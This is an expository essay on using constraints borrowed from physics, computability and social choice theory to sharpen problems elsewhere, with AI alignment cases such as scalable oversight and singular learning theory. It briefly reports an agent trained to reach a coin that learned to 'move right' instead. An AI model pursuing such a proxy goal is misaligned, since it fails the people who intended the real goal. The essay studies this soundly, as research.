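# Using constraints from one discipline to clarify problems in another, with cases from AI alignment

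## What it means to bring a constraint from one discipline into another

Some abstract questions stay open because too many answers meet their requirements. Researchers have sometimes made progress on such questions by importing a constraint from another field, such as a law of physics or a theorem about what computers can work out. One discipline justifies the imported constraint, and researchers use it to restrict the acceptable answers to a problem in another. Physicists did this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break a law of thermodynamics by sorting molecules, and mathematicians did it when they defined what makes an infinite sequence of digits random. More recently, people have tried this in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

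### Problems and their constraints

Between 1978 and 1981 the philosopher of science Thomas Nickles developed an account of problems that explains why an extra condition can help. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles (1978) asked how far the constraints on a solution determine the problem itself, using one historical case, the attempt between 1859 and 1900 to explain the radiation that a perfectly black body gives off when hot. In *Scientific Problems*, Nickles (1980) rejected three standard empiricist accounts and proposed a "constraint-inclusion model". By 1981 he had defined a problem as the demand for a solution plus all the constraints that the solution has to satisfy.

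Dardashti (2021), in *A Philosophical Perspective on Problems in Physics*, writes a problem as a pair ⟨G, C⟩, where G is the goal and C the set of constraints. Two physicists who share G but disagree about C are, strictly speaking, working on different problems. Most of C usually goes unstated. Banville (2018), in *A Practical and Practice-Sensitive Account of Science as Problem-Solving*, gives the example that the Earth is roughly round, which constrains the solution of every scientific problem, though hardly anyone needs to mention it. A strict behaviourist's ban on explaining behaviour by internal mental states, by contrast, shapes particular problems in psychology, and a critic may well reject it.

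The definition also answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, which asks how you would recognise what you are looking for if you don't know what it is. Nickles replied that you can know the constraints on a solution without knowing the solution. A chemist trying to find a molecule's structure, for example, already knows a good deal about which structures are possible. In a passage Birner quotes in *Taking Methodological Stock IV*, Nickles points out that general chemical knowledge limits the possible structures, and that each further piece of information about the molecule limits them again.

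A problem with no constraints has infinitely many admissible solutions, as Banville notes, and inquiry cannot get going. With only a few constraints, inquiry can go on for a long time without settling anything. To argue against an answer, you have to point to a condition that it fails. If the rival answers all meet every condition the disputants share, each side can object only by appealing to a condition the other doesn't accept, so the dispute moves to that condition and stays there. Duerr and Mills (2023), in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, put the interpretations of quantum mechanics in roughly this position, because accepted background knowledge doesn't force any one of them on us. They conclude only that the grounds for choosing may be more philosophical, not that the choice is irrational.

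More data will not always help. *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (Bridewell, 2010) describes programs that built quantitative models from measurements over time, using knowledge of the processes common in a scientific field. The developers expected that knowledge to limit the search enough, but the programs kept considering implausible models, and some nonsensical ones scored better numerically than the plausible ones. The developers then had to add explicit constraints based on things scientists know about good models but rarely write down.

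That case shows that a researcher who seems to add a constraint may only be stating one that was already assumed. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) argues that scientific problems are often ill-defined because nobody has fully stated what a solution must do, and the criteria shift as discoveries come in. Dardashti distinguishes new constraints from tacit ones by their effect on T, the set of possible solutions. A previously unrecognised constraint can shrink T, while making a tacit assumption explicit leaves it roughly the same.

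Duerr and Mills distinguish the background knowledge that a scientific community takes for granted from the more tentative statements that an individual problem-solver uses, often in an original way, and has to substantiate. An imported constraint is a mixture of the two. The second law of thermodynamics is background knowledge for a physicist, but it is a tentative statement for a philosopher who wants to use it against a theory of memory and still has to show that it applies.

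One might object that we are often stuck because we can't think of any satisfactory answer, not because we have too many to choose from. Banville discusses this objection and gives Nickles's reply that constraints mark out the range of acceptable solutions without supplying one. I think it also follows from the definition that an extra constraint never makes a new solution admissible. For someone with no candidates, it can only shorten the search by ruling out places to look.

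### Narrowing, replacing and proving impossible

The simplest use of an imported constraint is to rule out possible answers. Dardashti's example is the Bell inequality. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that if hidden properties of particles fix the results of measurements, and no influence passes between distant particles, then the results can be correlated only up to a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above the limit, and experiments find them. Anyone seeking a deeper theory to complete quantum mechanics still has many options, but can rule out local hidden-variable theories, except for "superdeterministic" ones, in which the choice of measurement is not independent of the hidden properties.

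A constraint can also change the question. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, claims that definite progress on ancient philosophical problems has almost always involved a "bait-and-switch", in which people replace an unanswerable riddle Q with a scientific or mathematical question Q′ that captures part of what they wanted to know, and then, with luck, answer Q′. A good Q′ captures enough of Q that nobody discussing Q afterwards could easily ignore the answer, and it is precise enough for people to see which experiments to run or which theorems to prove to make progress.

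Aaronson's model case is the Turing Test. In 1950 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with the question of whether a digital computer could pass for a human in a typed conversation. He did not say that the two questions were the same. He expected people to disagree about whether the substitution was appropriate, and thought their views deserved a hearing.

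Aaronson does something similar with free will, using constraints from physics to replace the traditional question. The traditional debate features a demon that knows the state of the whole universe and calculates everyone's future from it. Aaronson replaces the demon with a predictor that must obey the laws of physics and may not destroy the brain it studies, and asks how well it could forecast a person's choices. On this approach, the choices would count as free if no one could reliably give even their probabilities. Randomness alone would not be enough, since physicists can give exact probabilities for the decay of a radioactive atom. Whether brains are unpredictable in this way is an open question for physics and neuroscience, and researchers can study it without first settling the meaning of "free".

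Some people will say this misses the point, because they would call their choices free even if a computer had predicted every one of them days ahead, so long as they did the choosing. Aaronson acknowledges this view and disagrees with it, but he claims only that unpredictability has something to do with free will. That limited claim seems right to me. The disagreement does mean that whether a replacement question has the first property is a matter of judgement, and people who care about different parts of Q will judge differently.

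A further risk of precision is that some of the vagueness moves from the statement of a problem into the choice of measure. Physicists have long worried that the standard calculation gives the mass of the Higgs particle, about 125 gigaelectronvolts, only if enormous terms cancel almost exactly. Many wanted a theory without such an "unlikely conspiracy". In 1988 Barbieri and Giudice replaced the phrase with a numerical measure of fine-tuning, but as Dardashti remarks, one can then ask why they chose that measure over others.

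Finally, a set of constraints can be so strong that no answer meets them all. The standard example is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose that a group wants a rule for turning its members' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The rule should

- accept any combination of individual rankings;
- put A above B whenever everybody does;
- compare A with B without regard to how people rank other options;
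- let no single voter dictate the result.

Arrow proved that no rule does all of this.

Such a proof implies less than it first appears to. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) gives an example from the mid-1990s, when the US Forest Service had to plan land use in the Shoshone National Forest around a proposed oil and gas lease. An oil company, local industries and several government bodies all had a say, and they disagreed. On a naive reading of Arrow's theorem, no fair decision was possible, but the legally required environmental assessment put the plans in a natural order. If each party likes a plan less the further it lies from that party's favourite in that order, and the number of voters is odd, then some plan beats or ties every other in head-to-head votes. (The Forest Service could count itself twice to get an odd number.) It also needed only a plan that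 the parties would accept as fair, which is a looser requirement than Arrow's.

Freeborn and colleagues compare the assumptions of an impossibility theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem rules out one setting of the dials, but people can change the assumptions. Particle physicists did this with a theorem of Coleman and Mandula, which seemed to forbid any interesting way of combining the symmetries of space and time with the internal symmetries of particles. According to Dardashti, they got around it by relaxing one mathematical assumption about how to represent symmetries.

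An impossibility result can sometimes be avoided by giving up one of its assumptions, but this only helps if what remains is still the problem one cared about. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, notes that impossibility results have stopped whole research programmes. They can also be useful in practice. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) argues that they help people direct their efforts in a field like AI safety, where nobody yet knows what a final solution looks like.

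### Analogy, borrowed methods and reduction

Most other ways of borrowing ideas between disciplines don't rule anything out. Caputo, for instance, compares legal theory with AI alignment and suggests that each can learn from the other, since judges and AI systems both have to apply general rules to particular cases. An analogy like this may suggest a good idea even if the likeness is only partial. But a constraint must actually apply in the new discipline to rule anything out there. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, could not rule out any computer if it only resembled something true of computers.

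Borrowing a method also differs from borrowing a constraint. The Forest Service could borrow a framework for combining preferences from social choice theory. This would help people look for an answer, but it wouldn't by itself settle which answers are acceptable. A method can bring a constraint with it, though. If the Forest Service adopted that framework with its usual assumptions, Arrow's theorem would apply too.

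Importing a constraint from another discipline requires much less than reduction, which means deriving one theory from another, as physicists derive the laws of gases from the motions of molecules. You can use thermodynamics to reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without deriving any engineering from thermodynamics. In *Beyond reduction*, Craver makes the related point that the fields of neuroscience integrate their work by adding constraints on a shared, many-levelled description of a mechanism, and that formal derivation between theories is a poor model of this work.

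### Four questions to ask of each case

The following four questions are the standard for assessing every later case. They are original to this reference, although the literature offers good reasons for asking each one.

A theorem can be correct and still have no bearing on a neighbouring question. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) argues that certain results related to Bell's theorem are striking for the foundations of physics but have no force when the question is which classical devices engineers could build to reproduce quantum statistics. The mathematics is the same in both settings, but the models it is reasonable to allow are different.

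To show that a borrowed constraint excludes something, one has to name an answer that people took seriously and that the constraint rules out. The fact that the Earth is round is well supported, but it settles almost no disputes. Similarly, requiring a theory of mind to be physically possible doesn't help us choose between rival theories if all of them are physically possible.

*Is the constraint justified independently of the answer wanted?* In Dardashti's view, justifying a problem amounts to justifying its constraints, and the justifications range from strong empirical evidence to a bare statement of preference. In quantum mechanics, there were several supposed proofs before Bell's theorem that no hidden-variable theory could exist. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recalls that Bell began his own paper by explaining why those proofs fell far short. A proof is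 a good reason to give up on an answer only if its premises are good, and someone who already dislikes the answer may not examine the premises closely.

Some part of the original question is nearly always left over. Aaronson expects philosophers to go on debating how the original question Q relates to its replacement Q′ for centuries after somebody solves Q′, and he expects further questions Q″ and Q‴ to cover what Q′ left out. With free will, the part left over is large. Aaronson sets aside whether a choice is really "willed by you", on the ground that no observation could settle it.

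### Notions from computing and AI alignment

Many of the constraints in the later cases come from the theory of computation. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that one can follow without ingenuity. Turing defined this idea mathematically in 1936 with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) compares the tape to an infinite supply of paper, and the part that follows the rules to a mathematician doing a calculation.

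A problem is computable if some algorithm always finishes and gives the correct answer. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a problem is computable even if solving it would take billions of years. Some problems are still not computable. Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

In practice, we want a stricter notion. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes never exceeds a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take the same machine some 40 trillion years. Computer scientists therefore use polynomial time as a formal stand-in for "feasible",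 though an imperfect one, since n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial.

What can be computed efficiently depends on the machine. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* points out that a mathematician with paper and a physically possible computer may differ exponentially in what they can do efficiently, because the computer could be a quantum one. A quantum computer could find the prime factors of a very large number, a task for which we know no fast method on an ordinary computer. The mathematician could not efficiently predict the result, but could check it by multiplying the factors.

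An oracle is a black box that answers questions of a certain kind in one step. Theorists use oracles to study what an algorithm could achieve with a particular kind of outside help, without having to explain how that help works.

AI alignment needs both ideas, and it starts from a vague question. "What people intend" might mean their instructions, their considered wishes or their interests, and these can differ. Supervision is a more tractable part of the problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise work they could not check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. A proposed factorization of a number is easy to check, because multiplying the factors is quick and shows conclusively whether they are right. Nobody has a check like that for a long legal argument or a plan for running a company,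 so a theorist who wants to prove anything about overseeing such work has to decide what to assume about the person judging it.

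## Physical limits and physical intuition

Few constraints have as much evidence behind them as the laws of physics, so people with an open question in another field often turn to physics for help, though they don't always borrow a law. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann borrowed a belief about how physical systems settle into equilibrium, and some nineteenth-century economists may have borrowed little more than the equations.

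### Maxwell's demon and the cost of erasing a bit

The second law of thermodynamics rules out a machine that runs in a cycle, drawing heat from a single source and turning all of it into work. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a way around this. A wall with a tiny door divides a box of gas, and a creature that can see individual molecules opens the door to let fast ones pass in one direction and slow ones in the other. One side heats, the other cools, and an engine can run on the temperature difference, although the creature has done no work on the gas.

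In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard cut the puzzle down to a single molecule in a cylinder of volume V, whose surroundings keep it at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and attaches a weight so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition towards the empty end. A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The work it does while its space doubles is therefore

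∫ (kT/v) dv from V/2 to V = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat, and the demon can repeat the cycle any number of times.

If the second law holds, some step in the cycle must use at least as much energy as the weight gains. Most of Szilard's readers thought he meant the measurement, and the physicists Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor later attributed the energy use to the light that the demon needs to see the molecule. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM, who was studying computers, drew attention to operations whose input you cannot recover from their output. Erasing a bit is the simplest example, since 0 and 1 both become 0. A memory that is equally likely to hold either value has an entropy of k ln 2, and after erasure it has none. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which means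 taking in at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett used this to move the demon's cost to a different step. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains that a measurement only has to take the demon's memory from a blank state to "left" or "right". Nothing merges, so the demon can in principle do it reversibly, and there are idealised mechanisms that would. But the memory now holds a bit. Before the next cycle the demon has to clear it, and that costs the kT ln 2 it has just earned. (Szilard may have half seen this. Bennett notes that the mathematics at the end of the 1929 paper has the entropy rising during the reset.)

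On Bennett's analysis, only the merging of states unavoidably dissipates energy, and a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation to avoid merging states, provided the computer may keep a copy of its input. This ruled out the view, held by Brillouin, Gabor and John von Neumann, that every elementary act of handling information dissipates about kT of energy.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon first measured the heat released by erasing a bit in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a fuller account. The team's memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumped between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, creating two wells where the bead could sit, the left for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 kT to about 2.2 kT,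 dragged the bead to the left by moving the water past it, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and averaged it over a few hundred runs at each setting.

Slower erasure gave off less heat, and extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT. The agreement is a little looser than those figures suggest, because each measurement had an error of about 0.15 kT and the bead ended up in the correct well at most about 95% of the time. The averages include only the successful runs. Some single runs gave off less heat than the bound and a few absorbed heat, which the theory allows because the bound applies to the average.

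*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) describes a later experiment with a better control. The experimenters used a higher barrier, so that erasure always succeeded, and measured a limiting work of 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They then repeated almost the same manipulations without the tilt that pushes the particle to one side. The particle could now finish in either well, and the work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is good evidence that the work is needed to merge two states into one, not to move the barriers.

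The bound matters less to engineers. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) counted single electrons in a silicon memory cell of the type most computers use. Even with effectively unlimited time, the cell always gave off more heat than the bound. No voltage setting lets the circuit start an erasure in thermal equilibrium, so its own limit is stricter.

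The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton raise a more basic objection in *Exorcist XIV* (1999), about whether the constraint has any support independent of the conclusion. If the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system, the second law already applies to the pair, and the demon fails regardless of any link between information and entropy. If they don't, a defender of the law needs a new principle linking information to entropy, with evidence of its own, and Earman and Norton found no such evidence in the literature. They also point out that the failure of some demons can be explained without mentioning information. For example, a one-way valve light enough for a molecule to push open will also flap about from its own heat and let molecules through in both directions.

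They also described a demon that seems never to erase anything. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each program is written for the one memory state it has to reset. Bennett replies that both programs finish by jumping to the same first instruction. Two different machine states then have the same successor, which is a form of erasure.

Bennett concedes that Earman and Norton have "some justice" on their side in the dilemma, but defends Landauer's principle as an explanation. Someone told that the demon can't work because it would break the second law will still want to know which step goes wrong, and the principle is meant to identify that step. Jeffrey Bub, in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, insists that destroying information has an irreducible cost and acquiring it has none, though this addresses where the cost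 falls more than why we should believe there is one. Harvey Leff and Andrew Rex pointed to derivations of Landauer's principle that never mention the second law. Norton (2005) answered that these still assume ordinary thermal behaviour, which is sometimes enough to entail the law.

The most careful derivation is probably that of Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*. Myrvold starts from mechanics, together with heat baths in their standard equilibrium state, and proves a statistical version of the second law. He then considers a procedure that takes n distinguishable states to the same final state. If δᵢ is the entropy that the procedure creates when it starts from state i, then

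e^(−δ₁/k) + … + e^(−δₙ/k) ≤ 1.

You can make any one of the δᵢ as small as you like, but only by making others larger, and their average is at least k ln n. For a single bit, this bound is k ln 2.

Earman and Norton could say that Myrvold has assumed an ordinary thermal system, and they would be right. Whether this matters depends on what the argument is for. Someone who offers the demon's failure as evidence for the second law is arguing in a circle. Someone who takes the second law as given and asks how much heat a computer must produce is not, and that was Landauer's question. (Not everyone accepts this foundation. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, criticises the erasure account and argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle defeats the demon.)

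Norton has since accepted a version of the bound. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025), he derives that any single procedure that erases either value and leaves no trace of it in the surroundings must create at least k ln 2 of entropy. But he thinks the actual amount is always higher. At the scale of molecules, a process that creates only k ln 2 of entropy is only twice as likely to be finished as to have slipped back to its starting point, and odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k. Myrvold argues that such fluctuations don't stop us from approaching the ideal as closely as we like. The bead experiments don't obviously settle the disagreement, because Jun and colleagues deliberately left out the energy used by the camera, the computer and the lights.

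In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit using 22% less work than the Landauer bound. They stored the bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam and used a feedback circuit to create the two wells. They set the circuit to switch wells slightly late, which drained energy from the beam at each crossing and cooled it. They did not conclude that the bound was wrong, because the circuit has to store which side the beam came from in order to switch late, and they had not counted the work needed to erase that memory. If physicists explained away every low reading like this, the bound would be untestable. But Dago and Bellon could identify the hidden variable, and they calculated that in an extreme setting the measured work would be zero and the uncounted work exactly kT ln 2.

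### Dirichlet's principle

Riemann's piece of physics was much looser than the second law. In his 1851 dissertation, he needed to show that a certain kind of function exists. Choose values along the edge of a flat region. Is there a function u that takes those values on the edge and satisfies

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0

everywhere inside? A physicist would say that of course there is. If you hold the edge of a metal plate at fixed temperatures and wait, the temperature inside settles down to exactly such a function.

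Riemann's argument used the integral

D(u) = ∬ [(∂u/∂x)² + (∂u/∂y)²] dx dy,

which in electrostatics is proportional to the energy of a field. Suppose that some u makes D as small as possible among all functions with the right edge values. Then no small change to u inside the region can lower D, and a short calculation shows that u satisfies the equation. Since D is never negative, Riemann concluded that some function must make it smallest. He named this step Dirichlet's principle, after a teacher who had used it in lectures. It looked safe because physical systems do settle into states of least energy.

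The step is invalid. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive, but none of them is the smallest. In 1870, four years after Riemann's death, Karl Weierstrass showed that the same thing can happen with integrals. He considered

J(f) = ∫ x² f′(x)² dx from −1 to 1,

for smooth functions f with f(−1) = a and f(1) = b, where a and b are different. The factor x² makes steepness almost free near x = 0, so it pays to do all the climbing there. Weierstrass took

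f(x) = (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2) · arctan(x/ε)/arctan(1/ε),

which has the right values at both ends and climbs more and more abruptly as ε shrinks. For this function J is at most ε(b − a)²/(2 arctan(1/ε)). With a = 0, b = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.003, and you can bring it as close to zero as you like. But J can only equal zero if f′ is zero everywhere, so that f is constant, and a constant can't equal both a and b. No function attains the minimum.

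Weierstrass's example used a different integral from Riemann's, so it refuted Riemann's reasoning but not his theorem. Hermann Schwarz and Carl Neumann soon proved by other methods that the functions Riemann wanted exist for a wide range of regions. Around 1900 David Hilbert repaired the original argument. He took a sequence of functions for which D approaches its lower bound and proved that, under suitable conditions on the region and the edge values, some of them converge to a function that attains it. Mathematicians still use this "direct method" to prove that differential equations have solutions.

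The conditions are necessary. In 1871 Friedrich Prym found continuous edge values on a disc for which the equation has a solution but every function with those values has infinite energy D, so you can't find the solution by minimizing the energy.

Riemann's intuition was still very useful. It led him to believe the right theorems decades before anyone could prove them in the way he had intended. But it did not rule anything out. Metal plates reach a steady temperature, but this is evidence about the plates, not about whether the equation has a solution. If it had turned out to have none, physicists would have concluded that the equation was a poor model of a plate.

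### Utility as energy

The historian of economics Philip Mirowski thinks that economists borrowed from physics with much worse results. In *More Heat than Light* (1989), he argues that William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and their successors built the modern theory of prices by copying the physics of energy and changing the names. Some were open about the likeness. Irving Fisher's 1892 doctoral thesis, for example, has a table that pairs a particle with an individual, force with marginal utility (the extra satisfaction from a little more of a good) and energy with utility.

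In mechanics, a potential energy function gives the force at every point, and the work done between two points is the same along every path. Replacing position with quantities of goods, force with prices and potential energy with utility gives something that looks like a theory of the consumer. Mirowski objects that the economists took these equations without the conservation law that makes sense of them in physics, by which kinetic and potential energy add up to a constant. The economic counterpart would be that spending plus utility is constant, which nobody believes and which would mean adding money to satisfaction.

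Some of the replies were historical. Donald Walker, in "Economics as Social Physics" (1991), disputed that the economists had taken the substance of their theory from physics. Others, including Wade Hands in a 1993 volume of responses to the book, addressed the mathematics. In the modern theory, a consumer with a fixed income chooses the affordable bundle of goods with the highest utility. At that bundle, marginal utilities are proportional to prices but need not equal them, so prices are not the "force" that corresponds to utility. Any increasing transformation of a utility function, such as its cube, describes the same preferences. A law that added utility to spending would therefore have no definite meaning, and the theory of choice doesn't need one.

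A related worry about path independence had more force. In 1906 the mathematician Vito Volterra pointed out to the economist Vilfredo Pareto that with three or more goods a utility function may not exist. Economists now have a condition that must hold if one does. When the price of tea rises and the consumer gets just enough extra income to make up for it, the effect on coffee purchases must equal the effect that a similarly compensated rise in the price of coffee would have on tea purchases. Economists have tested this condition on data about what people buy.

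These replies defend the equations by separating them from physics. If consumer theory doesn't need the conservation of energy, then the success of energy physics is no evidence for the theory, and economists have to justify it by how people choose. So even if Mirowski is wrong about the history or the mathematics, physics did not constrain the answer.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saw something similar happening to his own subject. In his one-page 1956 editorial "The Bandwagon", he complained that people were applying it to biology, psychology, economics and much else, partly because it was fashionable. He thought many of its concepts would prove useful in other fields, but that finding applications was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". For example, only experiments can show whether a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder.

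Norton makes a similar complaint about Landauer's principle. In the usual analysis, erasing a bit that holds 0 with probability p takes at least −kT[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] of energy. This minimum shrinks towards zero as we become surer of the value, but our confidence doesn't change the device, which still has to work on either value. Norton knows of no single procedure that needs less energy as our confidence grows. He argues that the p ln p expression, which resembles Shannon entropy, is not a thermodynamic entropy, and that people have mistaken it for one by neglecting a constant in the standard formula.

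### Singular learning theory

Shannon's warning is useful when considering singular learning theory, which AI alignment researchers have taken up in the hope of predicting what a neural network will learn. Training adjusts a network's parameters, which may number in the billions, to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it fits the training data. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well but produce different behavior on new inputs, so predicting which settings training will find would help people judge whether a system is safe.

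The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a prior probability for each setting of the parameters and updates it on the data. Its central quantity comes from statistical physics. The free energy of a system is −kT ln Z, where Z adds up e^(−E/kT) over all states, E being the energy of each. A group of states can have a low free energy because its energy is low or because it contains a great many states. For a learner with parameters w, a prior φ(w) and an average loss Lₙ(w) on n examples, the corresponding quantity is

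Fₙ = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The lower the free energy of a region of parameters, the more probability a Bayesian learner gives it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states Watanabe's main result. If the model can represent the truth exactly, then for large n

Fₙ ≈ nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

Here Sₙ is the average loss of the true distribution on the sample, and the approximation omits a term that stays bounded. The learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m describe how the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as we demand a better fit. The volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum behaves like a constant times ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). A small λ means many near-optimal parameters lie close by.

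Two losses, each with two parameters, show the difference. The loss w₁² + w₂² is a round bowl. It is within ε of its minimum on a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero on the cross formed by the two axes, and has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If both parameters range from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal area is about 0.0003 for the bowl and 0.22 for the cross, which is some 700 times larger. Given a million examples and two regions that both contain perfect fits, one shaped like the bowl and the other like the cross, a learner would favour the cross by roughly 14,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors.

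For a Bayesian learner, this rules out parameter count as a general measure of complexity, an answer that statisticians took seriously. In ordinary models, λ is half the number of parameters, so every extra parameter adds the same complexity penalty. Neural networks are not ordinary in this sense, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. Their λ can be far below half the number of parameters, in which case counting parameters overstates their complexity.

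The formula also predicts sudden changes. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 5 higher. With few examples, the learner selects the solution with the smaller λ. It switches to the better fit once n/log n passes 5/0.01 = 500, at about 4,200 examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses competition between regions to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but much later abruptly starts to get new examples right. The paper also derives exact formulas for λ in some shallow networks.

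But engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. This method repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on small batches of data, and Levine stresses that whether it favours solutions with a small λ is an open question. Researchers usually work around this by treating the network as if it were a Bayesian learner confined to a small neighbourhood of the point that training has reached, and estimating λ there by random sampling. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes this approach and cites a series of experiments from 2025 and 2026 to support it. *Patterning* (2026) goes further and treats λ as a target, using measurements that connect a network's structure to its training data.

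The experimental results are mixed. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the height of its energy barrier. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether a law of the same form, using free energy, describes sudden changes in two small networks, one of which groks modular arithmetic. He also measured how λ grows with problem difficulty in several simple families of models. Some experiments recovered known scaling laws, while others departed from the theory. Estimates of λ also jump at particular moments in training, when a network seems to form new internal structure, but according to Levine the evidence so far comes mostly from relatively small networks and the validation is preliminary.

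Watanabe's theorem constrains Bayesian learners through geometry. It uses no physical law, and algebraic geometers already knew λ as the real log canonical threshold. Physics mainly supplies the vocabulary and also suggests hypotheses, such as the one about barriers, but these need their own evidence. The chemical law assumes random jostling at a fixed temperature, whereas the noise in gradient descent depends on the data and the current parameter values.

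Alignment researchers would also have to connect λ to what people want. Levine describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent kept going right. "Move right" and "reach the coin" fit the training data equally well, and the theory gives no reason to expect the intended one to have the smaller λ. If "move right" has the smaller λ, even an ideal Bayesian learner would favor it as the data grew, unless some examples had the coin somewhere else.

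## Limits of computability and the definition of a random sequence

Mathematicians prove the limits of computation, such as Turing's theorem about halting programs, instead of measuring them. The logician Alonzo Church, who published a similar result in the same year as Turing, soon used the idea behind it to repair a definition in probability theory.

### Von Mises's collectives

In 1919 Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician and philosopher, asked what makes a single sequence of coin tosses random. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, explain that he wanted random sequences to be the subject matter of probability theory, as lines and planes are the subject matter of geometry. He took the sequences to be infinite and called them collectives. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a collective has to satisfy two axioms:

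- The proportion of 1s among the first N terms approaches a limit p as N grows.
- If a selection rule picks out an infinite subsequence, the proportion of 1s in it approaches the same p.

A selection rule determines whether to include a term using only the terms before it. The sequence 010101… satisfies the first axiom with p = 1/2 but fails the second, because selecting every second term gives 1111…. Von Mises based the second axiom on the experience of gamblers, who had tried many systems and found none that worked. According to *Randomness*, he thought he was following the example of physicists, who had made the energy principle a foundation of their subject.

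If "selection rule" means any function at all, no sequence counts as random for any p other than 0 or 1. Take a sequence a₁a₂a₃… with such a p. One of the possible functions selects position n exactly when aₙ = 1. This function depends only on n, like the rule "select the prime-numbered positions", and it happens to match the sequence. It selects only 1s, so the frequency of 1s in the selection is 1 instead of p. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014) credits this argument to the mathematician Erich Kamke. Nobody could find the rule without already knowing the sequence, but the axioms don't require that anyone be able to find it.

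Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper in effect proposed a much smaller class of rules, which select a toss only if the last few tosses match a given pattern. One sequence that passes this test comes from writing out the whole numbers in binary, 1 10 11 100 101 and so on. Anyone can work out the next digit of this sequence, so von Mises rejected the proposal.

### Countable and computable rules

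Abraham Wald found a better restriction in 1935, after hearing Popper speak at a mathematical seminar in Vienna. He allowed only rules that can be written in a fixed system of logic. Such a system has countably many formulas, which means they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it has countably many rules. For each rule, the probability that a sequence of fair tosses fails the test is zero. The probability of failing at least one of countably many such tests is also zero, so almost every sequence passes them all.

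Wald could also build a collective from the rules. If the only rule is "select the odd-numbered positions", his recipe alternates 1s and 0s among the selected terms and does the same among the remaining terms, which gives 11001100…. This sequence doesn't look random, but it only has to keep the same frequency of 1s under one rule. With several rules, the recipe groups positions by which rules select them and alternates 1s and 0s within each group. The full recipe adds further rules at long intervals.

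Church objected in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940) that any choice of a system of logic would be arbitrary. He proposed to admit exactly the rules that an algorithm can calculate. He pointed out that a roulette player can't use a system that corresponds to a function "known to exist but not given by explicit definition", and that even a definition is useless without a way to calculate the function's values. By 1940 logicians had defined "calculable" in several ways and proved the definitions equivalent, so this boundary did not depend on the choice of notation.

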